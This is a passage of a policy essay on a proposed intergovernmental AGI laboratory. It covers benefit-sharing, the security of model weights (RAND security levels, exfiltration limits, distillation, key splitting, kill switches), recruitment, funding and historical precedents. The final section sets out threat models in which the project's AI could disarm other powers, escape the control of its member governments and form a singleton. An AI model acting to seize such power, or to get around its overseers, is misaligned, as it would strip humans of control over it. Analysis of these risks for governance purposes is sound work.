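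In May 2026, more than thirty years after the convention came into force, the Enterprise consisted of an interim director and one research assistant. It has paid out nothing because commercial mining of the deep seabed has not begun, as Eco-Business' *Deep-sea mining rules stall despite mounting urgency* notes. The Authority's members were still negotiating the mining rules in July, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), and 46 countries wanted a moratorium or a pause.

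The Metals Company, whose subsidiaries hold exploration contracts with the International Seabed Authority, has tried to bypass the Authority by applying under a 1980 US law for American permits that cover many of the same areas. The United States has never joined the convention, and Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that the legality of such permits under international law is disputed. The Authority warns that applications made outside the treaties overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres reserved for the Enterprise.

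The Enterprise has had no mining income to share, so its failure to pay isn't simply a broken promise. Its potential partners also say that the unfinished rules deter them from investing. But the countries with the money and technology weakened the terms before any income arrived, and the United States stayed out even after the others had made concessions. An AI laboratory would probably have income much sooner. Its poorer members would be safer if the founding treaty fixed their shares and the date of the first payment.

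### Could a monopolist be held to its promises?

At the start, other countries could threaten to build their own advanced AI if the laboratory broke its promises. That threat would weaken as their researchers left, their chips aged and the laboratory moved further ahead. Suppose a successful rival would cost the laboratory's members $100 billion a year. The members would have a selfish reason to pay the country of 1.4 billion people its $9 billion as long as that country had more than a 9% chance of building such a rival. If the chance fell to 1%, the same reasoning would justify paying only $1 billion.

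The laboratory might also threaten to withhold its benefits. Dennis and colleagues warn that if countries come to rely on foreign AI for their economies and public services, the supplier could demand political concessions for continued access. Governments also have a poor record of keeping much cheaper promises to share wealth. In 2023, only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeded the UN's target of spending 0.7% of national income on foreign aid.

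Other countries would keep some influence. The laboratory would need their help to stop secret projects on their territory, and would need it more if training became cheaper. Countries that made chips or chipmaking equipment could also withhold them. This influence would last only until the laboratory could make its own chips and find secret projects without help, which very capable AI might eventually allow.

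A treaty could add other guarantees, each with a weakness:

| Guarantee | What it would protect | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Several years of payments, held in advance by a neutral country | Income during a dispute | The money would run out, and it could not replace access to models |
| Chips on the recipient's territory | Computing power | The chips would age, and would be of little use if the laboratory withheld the weights |
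| Copies of older models | Basic services if the laboratory cut off access | The models would fall behind, and nobody could recall a dangerous one |
| A right to resume national development after a breach | The threat to compete | The country might be years behind, and using the right could restart the race |
| Shutdown switches and divided encryption keys | A check on misuse of the laboratory | Forethought would give them only to the founders, and a shutdown would also hurt countries that relied on the models |
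| AI trained not to serve any one country or person | Outsiders' sovereignty | Whoever could retrain the AI might remove the restriction |

A country can most easily trust benefits that arrive before it gives up its alternatives. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with digital infrastructure and with narrow AI for fields such as healthcare and farming, which carry less risk than access to general models. The country would keep its new power lines, data centres and trained engineers even if the laboratory later cut it off. It would then be better able to use tool AI or buy from someone else, though it would still not be an equal partner.

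The countries most dependent on such promises have had little part in writing the rules for AI so far. A UN review cited by Dennis and colleagues found that 118 countries had joined none of seven major international AI initiatives outside the UN. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) also found that AI governance had no systematic way of sharing benefits. If these countries negotiated together before the laboratory opened, they could make their help in enforcing the ban conditional on early payments and a tribunal they could use. They would have much less to bargain with once the laboratory had its monopoly.

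## Could the laboratory be kept secure?

These ways of sharing assume that the laboratory controls its models. If a country stole the models, it could get the benefits without obeying the treaty.

The model's weights are the most valuable thing to steal, because a thief can use them at once. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, puts the cost of running a large model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). By comparison, GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train.

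The laboratory's training methods would be harder to protect. As Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, methods exist in code, documents and people's memories, and some are simple enough to pass on in a short conversation. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. A thief needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use a method, but can then apply it to one model after another. If the treaty kept most chips away from outsiders, the most likely users of a stolen method would be member governments that already had data centres. A leaked method could also weaken the ban by letting people train advanced AI with fewer chips.

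Nobody can copy the chips, but an army could seize them along with the building. The staff know the methods and have access to the weights, so a foreign intelligence service might try to bribe, threaten or recruit them.

Like AI companies, an international laboratory would have to guard against outside states and disloyal employees. It would also have to guard against its own member states, which might ask their citizens on the staff to pass on what they learned, and against the host country, whose police and soldiers could walk in.

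### How well can anyone protect the weights?

RAND defined five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop. The figure for each level is a rough upper limit on what that attacker spends on one operation.

| Level | Attacker | Attacker's resources | Some of the defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 | Access controls, basic staff training |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights stored only on servers, outside security reviews |
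| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten experts, several months, $1 million | Restricted software for reaching the weights, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Leading state agency on a standard operation | 100 experts, a year, $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
| 5 | Most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

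Insiders belong at level 3 although they have far less money than a syndicate, because they already have access.

As the only source of advanced AI, the laboratory would be a top-priority target from the day it opened, so it would need level 5. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve that level and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites RAND's work to suggest that private companies may be unable to secure very powerful AI alone. An international laboratory could get help from several governments, but every agency that helped design its defences would also learn their weaknesses.

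The experts RAND interviewed disagreed widely about the higher security levels. Some thought level 3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

Today's leading companies are well short of level 5. On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, as Faisal (2026) recounts in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But in August Anthropic had described sophisticated insiders, and states using previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and said that no frontier developer had good enough security against them. If the laboratory began with the companies' largest existing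 models, as MAGIC would, foreign states might already have copies.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) lists 43 controls meant to achieve security level 5 by 2028 or 2029. This first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staffing, which take years to prepare. A laboratory that opened in a hurry in the companies' existing data centres would probably lack many of these controls.

### Sharing the models makes them easier to steal

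One of RAND's level 4 measures is hardware that limits how fast data can leave the machines holding the weights. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes and an average word of text takes six bytes. If a million people each receive 1,000 words a day, the machines must send out six gigabytes a day. With the limit set at that rate, a thief who took over the whole connection would need 333 days to remove the weights. With 100 million users, the limit would have to be 100 times higher, and the thief would need just over three days.

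A laboratory that released only scientific results could set a very low limit, which is a point in favour of MAGIC's plan to release those results first. RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits would work and whether they would severely hamper legitimate use.

Customers can also copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other Chinese companies of doing this through millions of requests to American models. The companies allegedly used proxies and resellers to get around location restrictions on customers. Under a treaty, inspectors could treat the copier's training run as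 a violation only if it exceeded the compute limit.

### What MAGIC's security would cost

Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC's sensitive computers cut off from outside networks and housed in a building with guards, cameras and biometric locks. Work would be divided so that each researcher knew only what their own part required. Researchers would pass strict background checks, accept monitoring of their private lives and sign secrecy agreements backed by the threat of prison. After leaving, they could not work on similar AI projects elsewhere.

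Contractual limits on where former staff can work would do little against the most dangerous leavers. Advanced AI would already be illegal outside the laboratory, and a contract would hardly deter someone prepared to join a secret foreign project. The limits might mainly keep former staff out of companies that build tools.

Dividing research into compartments slows it by hiding results from people who could build on them. At the highest security level that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, but AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Staff might also have to live on site, travel less and give up remote work, which would put off some recruits.

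Safety could suffer too, because two teams might both miss a flaw that appeared only when their methods were combined. The laboratory could let a small group of reviewers see all the work, but a spy in that group would then have full access.

Hausenloy and colleagues suggest locating the laboratory in a neutral country such as Singapore, which has technical expertise, a stable government and strong relations with both the United States and China. Neither great power could then take over the laboratory simply by sending in its own police. But Singapore could not hold off either of them in a war, and its own government would control the site. RAND warns that model weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power against domestic targets.

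### One site or several

A single site would need only one set of defences, and fewer people would have access to the weights. If several sites each held a full copy, a thief could choose the weakest. If each site had a 2% chance of a successful theft in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one theft across five sites would be 9.6%.

If the laboratory had only one site, a missile strike could end the project, or one state could seize all of it. As a compromise, the laboratory could run its best models at one main site, do other research elsewhere and store encrypted backups in several countries. Researchers at the smaller sites would have to send their most important experiments to the main site, so the main site's host country would still have an advantage.

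### Spies on the staff

Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, as evidence that large secrets can be kept. They write that the military hid the project's nature from 1942 to 1946, although 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. Most of the public did not know about it until the bombing of Hiroshima, but the Soviet government knew earlier.

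Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, joined the project with a British team in 1943 and later worked on the plutonium bomb at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico. In June 1945, a month before the first test, he gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, which closely followed the American design, in 1949, before Fuchs confessed in 1950.

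American officials had relied on British assurances about Fuchs. As with Khan's theft of Urenco's centrifuge designs, one partner's lax security exposed the other partners' secrets too. But two other Soviet sources at Los Alamos, the physicist Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass, were American, so an all-American staff would have leaked too. If an AI laboratory included rival countries, their governments could also put pressure on some researchers by threatening their families at home.

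The army wanted scientists at Los Alamos to know only what their own jobs required. Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, won permission for them to discuss one another's work because they could solve problems faster together. This also meant a spy could learn more, though the army's restrictions would not have kept the bomb's design from Fuchs, who was working on it.

NATO members have shared secrets for decades. Staff see only what their jobs require, and each government vets its own citizens, so the system depends on the honesty of every national vetting office. In 2009 an Estonian court convicted Herman Simm of treason for passing NATO secrets to Russia. He had run the defence ministry department responsible for protecting them. NATO can survive such leaks partly because its members can plan together without sharing their most sensitive technology, but an AI laboratory's main secret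 would be its technology.

The laboratory could vet its own recruits, but it would need police and intelligence records that governments might refuse to share. If it required a second member's approval for each recruit, rivals could block one another's best researchers. It would also have to find security staff whom every member trusted. AI companies have been hiring from American intelligence to counter foreign spies, as Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. In an international laboratory, other members might wonder whether such people still worked for the US government.

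### Splitting the key

Forethought suggests dividing the key with Shamir's secret sharing, which hides it in a curve, so that any six of the nine founders can unlock the weights.

A simple version requires any two of three people. The secret number, say 7, is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. The line has a random slope, say 3, so its equation is *y* = 7 + 3*x*. Each person receives a different point on the line, (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and find the 7. One person alone cannot, because a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere.

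For six of nine, the project would use a curve with five random coefficients:

*f*(*x*) = *K* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵

Here *K* is the key, and each founder receives one of the values *f*(1) to *f*(9). Any six values determine the curve and therefore *K*, but five are consistent with every possible key. Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime number, so that nobody can infer anything about the key from the size of a share.

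Any six of the nine founders could unlock the model, and any four could block it. If four lost or destroyed their shares, nobody could ever recover the model from storage. The method protects a stored model well, since a spy would have to steal shares from six governments.

### Whoever hosts the machines

To run a model at a practical speed, chips need its unencrypted weights in memory, because computing on encrypted numbers is still much too slow for a model of this size. Training is even harder to protect, because the weights stay in memory for months and the finished model exists on the host's territory before anyone has locked it. Once six founders had unlocked a model in an American data centre, the American government could seize the building while the model was running and would no longer need the other founders' shares.

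Confidential computing, which uses protected hardware, would make this harder. The chip keeps the weights encrypted until they reach a sealed part of the processor. It also proves to the founders which software it is running before they release the key. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the next step in securing weights, but the technology was not ready for this use in mid-2024.

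Protected chips should keep out most hackers and technicians with only ordinary access. But a government that held the machines could spend months opening the chips or measuring the signals they give off, and it might also order the manufacturer to help. Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, is American, so the other founders would be relying on a company subject to the government they most needed to restrain.

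The founders could also make their permission expire, with the machines erasing the key unless six founders renewed the permission every day. A host that seized the machines could then use the model for at most a day, as long as the hardware withstood attack. But four founders could stop the laboratory's work by withholding renewal, and a long communications failure would also stop it.

Forethought's proposed kill switches for the data centres would be hard to make reliable. If a switch needed a signal to trigger it, the host could cut the line before the signal was sent. If it triggered whenever a signal stopped, an accidental fault could set it off. A working switch could stop the host from using the laboratory's chips, but not from using model weights that someone had already copied. Two terabytes of weights would fit on a drive the size of a phone, and running a model takes far fewer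 chips than training one.

The United States has most of the world's AI computing capacity, so it could easily run a stolen copy elsewhere. The switches would be a stronger deterrent in Singapore, which has far fewer chips of its own and would have to defy both the United States and China to keep a stolen copy.

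## Could an intergovernmental laboratory match private companies in talent and speed?

Good security can protect a lead over other developers, but the laboratory would first have to gain one. The speed it needed would depend on how well states enforced the ban on everyone else. If they enforced it perfectly, nobody could overtake the laboratory, however slowly it moved. But if it moved slowly, its members would wait longer for medicines and revenue, and some might lose patience and leave.

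Enforcement is unlikely to be perfect, so the laboratory might have to compete with secret projects. If it starts with a lead equal to two years of a secret project's work but advances at half the project's speed, the project catches up in four years. At three quarters of the project's speed, the lead lasts eight years. A secret project would probably be slower than the laboratory, since it would have to hide its chips and could not recruit openly. An exclusive laboratory therefore needs to match only the projects that survive the ban, not today's companies. It would also have to stay ahead of companies making legal tools, because members would gain little from a laboratory whose models were worse than those on sale.

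A joint project with powerful rivals outside it would have to move much faster than one protected by a ban on competitors. Intelsat for AGI would begin without China, and Forethought wants it to pay for very large training runs so that it stays decisively ahead. The partnership of mid-sized economies proposed in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* would have no such ban and would compete with American and Chinese companies from the start.

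Even a laboratory without rivals would need excellent staff, because people have to understand a system well to know when to stop building it.

### Money

CERN's 25 member states are contributing 1.23 billion Swiss francs in 2026, and its associate members another 44 million, for a total of about $1.6 billion at $1.25 to the franc. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the planned capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta for the same year at $720 billion to $740 billion. That averages about $2 billion a day, more than CERN's members contribute in a year.

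This comparison exaggerates the gap, because most of the companies' new data centres will serve customers, and some of the money goes on things like Amazon's warehouses. Training a frontier model costs much less. The *Blueprint* projects these costs from past growth rates:

| Year | Leading training run | Leading computing cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
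| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

The training figures are rough and cover hardware and electricity but not staff. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had expected runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026. By the *Blueprint*'s figures, a laboratory with CERN's income could pay for one leading run in 2026 if it rented the chips, and would have about half a billion dollars left for everything else. By 2028, the same income would cover a quarter of a run.

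Governments could raise far more than CERN's budget if they wanted to. A hundred billion dollars a year would be about 0.2% of the combined economic output of the nine founding countries in Forethought's proposal. What governments pay for particle physics is a poor guide to what they would pay for a share in advanced AI. As the only seller of advanced AI, the laboratory could also borrow against its future revenue.

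Getting the money quickly would be harder. Companies can change their plans within a quarter, while most parliaments vote on budgets once a year. CERN's council expects to decide around 2028 on its next large collider, which would cost about 15 billion francs. Most of that would come from CERN's ordinary budget over many years. An AI laboratory that had to wait for a vote before each new cluster would often buy its chips a generation late. The founding treaty could prevent this by committing members to several years of payments and letting the laboratory borrow.

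### Pay and recruitment

OpenAI's British company had an average of 110 staff in 2025, and each cost it about £2.3 million on average (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). The average cost per person was £1.1 million the year before, according to *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese summary of a *Guardian* story. Anthropic's staff now cost more than $100,000 per person per month (Hale, 2026, *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*).

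The best-known researchers earn much more than these averages. Huxiu reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI said Meta offered some of them signing bonuses of up to $100 million in 2025, but that a Meta spokesman denied anyone had received a bonus that large and said the figure combined several kinds of pay.

International organisations pay much less than OpenAI. The United Nations bases its professional salaries on those of the best-paid national civil service, in practice the American one. In Geneva or New York, its professional staff typically take home between about $100,000 and $250,000 a year, free of income tax. A CERN job advertisement, *Project budget and resource coordinator*, offers a tax-free salary, a pension, child allowances, moving help and a contract that can run for eight years. These terms are good for most people, but someone on OpenAI's average pay in London would keep several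 times as much as a senior UN official, even after losing nearly half of it to British income tax.

A treaty could give the laboratory its own pay scale. Paying a thousand researchers $3 million each would cost $3 billion a year, almost twice CERN's income but about half the projected price of a leading cluster in 2026. The obstacle is more political than financial, because member governments would have to defend paying the average researcher about thirteen times the British prime minister's salary.

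Matching the form of the pay would be harder. Shares made up about two thirds of the cost of OpenAI's British staff, and they can make people rich if the company grows. An ordinary intergovernmental body has no shares. Intelsat for AGI would have them, since Forethought would let individuals buy equity, but employees who owned shares would gain personally from early releases.

An exclusive laboratory might not have to pay today's salaries for long. Huxiu's article argues that companies pay a premium to keep talent from rivals, and that this premium would shrink once the race ended. If the law allowed only one employer to develop advanced AI, people who wanted to do that work could not do it anywhere else. Tool companies would still bid for them, though, and the laboratory would have to recruit its first staff before the ban had changed the market. The premium would not shrink for a joint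 laboratory without a monopoly.

High pay doesn't guarantee a stable team. In one year, Meta hired 778 research scientists and lost 785, according to Huxiu. Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150%, with a median time at the company of only 0.8 years. Growth alone could explain that short median. If a staff of 100 grows to 250 in a year, at least 60% of them have been there less than a year, so the median would be under a year even if nobody had left. Anthropic's growth suggests that researchers will join an employer whose purpose they believe in, at least when it also pays well. The *Blueprint* also counts on purpose to attract researchers, because leading researchers have criticised the secrecy of private AI development.

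Governments would find it difficult to hire at that speed. An American top-secret clearance often takes more than six months, which is a large part of the time a typical Anthropic researcher has worked there so far. Researchers might also have to move abroad with their families, and the strict security the laboratory needs would make the move less appealing.

National quotas could do more damage. Members that paid for the laboratory would want their citizens to have jobs in it. If a country paid 15% of the budget and received 15% of the posts in return, but only 5% of the best candidates came from there, two thirds of its appointees would displace stronger candidates. Members could instead accept quotas for administrative jobs, data centres or training places, and leave research appointments to a scientific panel.

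### The 87 researchers and the pooled chips

The *Blueprint* argues that its bridge powers have enough talent to reach the frontier because 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or currently work in countries other than the United States and China. The 100 are the people with the most citations among those tagged "machine learning" on Google Scholar in October 2025.

Someone born in India who has spent twenty years at Google in California therefore counts towards the 87, as does an American at a university in London. The total does not show how many of the 87 already live in a country that might join, or how many would move. Many of them left for American employers, so the figure may reflect the researchers other countries have lost as much as those they could attract. Citations also build up over a career and are a poor guide to who can keep a cluster of 100,000 chips running.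 Engineers at frontier companies now publish little of what they do.

The number does support the narrower claim that a well-funded laboratory outside the United States and China would have experienced people to approach, because AI talent does not depend on being born in either country. A better test of whether they would join would be to offer a sample of them jobs with a stated salary, location and computing budget, and see how many accept.

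Computing power is easier to check. In the large clusters that Epoch AI knew of in October 2025, the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100 chips, China had 231,000, and the other G7 countries had 79,000 combined. The *Blueprint* predicts that Europe will close some of this gap. JUPITER, a public supercomputer in Germany, has 24,000 processors, and the European Union planned five "AI Gigafactories" with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027.

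If each of those chips matched an H100 and ran at 40% of its top speed, one Gigafactory would need about five months to do as much computation as Grok 4's training used, and JUPITER alone would need about twenty. Europe could therefore repeat the largest known training run of 2025 at a single site, perhaps two or three years later, which is enough to build a strong model but not to lead. The *Blueprint* accepts that bridge powers cannot match American spending and suggests that they bet on new methods, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did when it came close to the frontier at lower cost. It also concedes that the chips would come from American companies, which would let the US government slow or stop the project.

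Progress so far has been slow. In September 2026, *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* (Koukoulopoulos, 2026) described a European call for bids to build up to seven Gigafactories. The EU offered up to €10 billion of public money and expected at least €20 billion more from elsewhere. A call in 2026 leaves little time to build anything by 2027. The whole €30 billion, spread over several years, is about what the four American companies spent every two weeks that summer. Dividing the chips among seven sites would please more governments than putting them all in one, but it would make training a single large model harder.

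### ITER, the Large Hadron Collider and the genome race

Intergovernmental science has both failed and succeeded at large projects:

| Project | Approved or begun | Planned date | Actual or current date | Planned cost | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project | 1990 | 2005 | 2003 | $3 billion | About $2.7 billion |
| Large Hadron Collider | 1994 | 2005 | 2008 | 2.6 billion francs | About 480 million francs more by 2001 |
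| ITER | 2006 | 2016 | 2034 | About €5 billion | More than €20 billion |

ITER's seven members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. They provide about 90% of their contributions as finished components, because each wanted its own industry to learn how to build a fusion reactor. Europe makes five of the nine sections of the reactor's vacuum vessel and South Korea makes four. In 2022 engineers found that the edges of some sections were the wrong shape for welding and that cooling pipes on other parts had cracked. The central organisation had to coordinate national agencies with their own budgets and contractors, and it could not simply dismiss a supplier that a member had chosen. Nobody knows exactly what ITER will cost, because members pay for components in their own currencies and do not have to report the full amount.

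CERN built the Large Hadron Collider more centrally. It already had a tunnel, experienced staff and a steady income, and it designed the machine and placed most of the contracts itself. CERN also spreads its purchases among its members, but in a way that harms the design less. If the lowest bidder is from a country that has already had its share of contracts, a bidder from a country that has not can win by matching the price, as long as its first offer was within 20% of the lowest bid.

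The collider still had setbacks. A magnet from Fermilab, an American laboratory, broke in a pressure test in 2007. Nine days after the first beam circulated in September 2008, a faulty electrical joint caused damage that took more than a year to repair. But the project survived, whereas the US Congress cancelled a larger American collider in 1993 after spending about $2 billion on it. A treaty can protect a long project if one country's government changes its mind.

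CERN is now rebuilding the collider to produce many more collisions. CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026) lists late components, a supplier that withdrew and detector schedules that remain "extremely challenging", but the main installation was still on schedule to begin in July 2026. CERN's members can decide routine business without unanimity. For its finance committee to recommend that report, a majority of the states voting had to approve, and that majority had to provide at least 51% of all contributions.

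The Human Genome Project tested whether a public consortium could respond to a private competitor. It had been running for almost eight years when the scientist Craig Venter helped found Celera in 1998. The company promised to sequence the human genome within three years for about $300 million. The public project brought forward its deadline, raised more money and moved most of the work into five large centres. The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000.

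Celera's lower cost is partly misleading, because Celera started later, with better machines, and used the data that the public laboratories released every day. The public Human Genome Project caught up because it could buy the same sequencing machines, from Celera's sister company, and because its funders let it concentrate the work. It was also under pressure from a competitor, which an exclusive laboratory would not be. The project shared everything, while a secure AI laboratory would have to keep its best methods secret.

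These cases suggest that an AI laboratory should have one design team, a few large sites and contributions in cash. If members divided the work as ITER's members did, with each responsible for part of the training system, one late contribution could delay the model. Each member would also learn to build its part, which the laboratory is supposed to prevent.

Even CERN was slow to start by AI standards. Its founders signed its convention in 1953, and its first accelerator started operating in 1957. If governments signed an AI treaty in 2027 and moved at the same pace, the laboratory would open in 2031.

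### Research done by AI

Automated research may shorten the time available, but it could also make it easier to do without famous researchers. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments and interpret the results on eight open-ended problems in AI development, such as choosing training data or improving a language model. The model being tested described each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent carried it out, using the same agent in every trial. Each attempt could use 40 hours on one H100 chip. For comparison, 24 human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn kept the best human attempt.

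The strongest model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as those best attempts, though the uncertainty is large (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). At a ratio of 2.3, it would need about 17 hours of chip time to reach a result that took the expert 40. An attempt cost $282 on average for the model and $9,123 for an expert, counting the expert's time at $119 an hour. A frontier company pays its researchers several times that rate.

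A laboratory that couldn't hire a hundred top researchers might therefore make up part of the difference with a good model and enough chips. This would favour governments, which can buy chips more easily than they can change their pay scales. But the laboratory would need a model as good as its rivals', and companies may keep their strongest models to themselves. Koukoulopoulos notes that OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with an internal model that the company describes as significantly more capable than the one it sells.

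Falling behind could also become a greater disadvantage. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models on TasteVal has doubled about every three months. If that continued, a laboratory whose models were six months out of date would need four times as much computing power for the same experiments. The statistical range for the doubling time is 1.7 to 5 months, so the laboratory could need anywhere from about 2 to 12 times as much. The gap looks much smaller when Jaffe and Sherburn compare only the final results, ignoring how much computing power each model used. That measure has doubled every 14.6 months, so six months would make a difference of about a third.

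Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. If it were roughly right, a laboratory that took as long to set up as CERN did would open too late.

Progress would probably be slower in practice. The TasteVal problems give quick, clear scores and fit on one chip. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient, although the sample was too small for statistical significance. The models also tuned and combined existing methods, and none of 540 final submissions contained a component new to the literature.

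Another test suggests that people are still better at deciding which methods to try. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 proposals from literature available in 2025 and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models did about as well as human research communities at finding broad directions but much worse at finding specific approaches. The test measures resemblance to human research more directly than quality, because a model could score badly by proposing something good that nobody had tried. Quality is hard to score because experts disagree about it. When Anthropic had experienced safety researchers choose between pairs of research proposals, it estimated that other researchers would agree with their choices about 77% of the time.

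For now, AI tools would let the laboratory run experiments with fewer people, but it would still depend on people to choose problems and judge whether results can be trusted. Safety researchers do much of this work, and a public laboratory with a cautious mission might appeal to them more than to most engineers. The same tools would also help a secret project, which could use copies of a stolen model in place of researchers it could not risk recruiting.

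### Hiring companies, merging them or buying their teams

The quickest way to open a laboratory is to use an organisation that already works. Forethought proposes contracting development to one or more AI companies, which would keep their own staff, pay and ways of buying equipment. The member governments would control the work mainly through the contract, and the companies would know far more about the system than the governments did.

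At American nuclear weapons laboratories, the government has long owned the site and equipment, while a contractor employs and manages the staff. The University of California ran Los Alamos alone from 1943 to 2006, and most of the staff stayed when a new operator took over. An AI laboratory could similarly own the chips, code and model weights, and have the right to transfer the staff to another operator. It could then replace the company running it without losing the model. A company that brought its own models and methods would probably resist giving them up, or ask a very high price.

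The laboratory could also hire two companies. In 2014 NASA paid Boeing and SpaceX to develop separate spacecraft for astronauts. SpaceX carried its first crew in 2020. Boeing didn't carry one until 2024, and NASA brought that spacecraft home without its crew because of concerns about its safety. If NASA had hired only Boeing, it would still have had no American spacecraft to carry its crews. Two AI contractors could also check each other's work, but they might race for the next contract.

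Paying contractors a bonus for each new capability would reward haste. Paying all their costs plus a percentage would reward larger and more expensive training runs. A fixed fee, with a bonus when outside testers found few serious faults, would suit a cautious project better, as long as the contractor did not choose the testers. The laboratory would need its own experts to manage this arrangement. Employing a hundred people at OpenAI's average London pay would cost about £230 million a year, much less than the price of a computing cluster.

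Merging the companies into the laboratory would give it nearly all the leading staff and remove its strongest competitors. Mergers can be quick. Google combined its two main AI groups in April 2023 and released the first Gemini model that December, but those groups already had the same owner. Buying separate companies could be expensive. According to IT之家, OpenAI hopes to be worth about $1 trillion when it goes public, more than 600 times CERN's annual income. Governments could offer shareholders part of the laboratory's future profits instead of cash, but those shareholders would want it to make profits. Google DeepMind would also be hard to separate from the chips and data centres that Alphabet owns.

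A merger would give governments full legal ownership but leave them no less dependent on the companies' former managers. If those managers ignored instructions, governments would have no other company to hire, and few outsiders could tell whether a technical excuse was true.

Buying a team is cheaper. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, and paid the company about $650 million, mainly to license its models. A laboratory that did the same would employ the researchers directly, so its director could give them orders and its treaty could bind them to secrecy. The public would have more control than under a contract, but the work would start more slowly. Unless the laboratory also licensed the team's old code and models, the staff would have to rebuild them without using their former employer's trade secrets.

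The laboratory could take these routes in sequence, starting with contractors, then hiring its own experts to supervise them, and taking over the work once those experts could run a training project themselves. The contractors would have little reason to help with this handover, so the first contract would have to require them to train their replacements.

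## Would the laboratory concentrate power dangerously?

A laboratory that hired the best staff and stayed ahead of every secret project might become too strong for the governments that created it to control. Those governments would have outlawed its competitors, and its AI might eventually be able to defeat their armies or run their economies. Voting rules would then restrain the laboratory only as long as the people running it chose to obey them.

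In *AGI and World Government*, published by Forethought, MacAskill and Hadshar explain how the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice without anyone planning it. If alignment works, the project has to decide whom its AI should obey. The obvious choice is to give the project's governing board the last word, including the power to change the AI's rules. If a large intelligence explosion follows, the board controls systems far more capable than anyone else's. MacAskill and Hadshar speculate that such systems might soon automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. The board could still hand power back, but nobody could force it to.

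International membership adds checks within the project but makes outside pressure less effective. MacAskill and Hadshar concede that threats that might force a single country to share its model, such as war or an embargo on chipmaking equipment, would work less well against a group of countries. A group would have larger armies and fewer potential enemies, and it might control the whole chip supply chain.

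*What is a Singleton?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a machine. A singleton could prevent arms races and other failures of coordination, and Bostrom thought it more likely than not that humanity would eventually form one. But he wrote that if a singleton goes bad, "a whole civilization goes bad". A bad singleton would have no better-run rivals to overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or inspire its reformers, as a badly governed country may have today. With good enough surveillance, it might last forever.

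The objection is much stronger against MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI, which could go on to build superintelligence, than against GUARD or the CIGI plan, which would at first forbid even the laboratory from doing the most dangerous work. A laboratory working one step above the legal limit for everyone else would have valuable technology but could hardly overpower its members.

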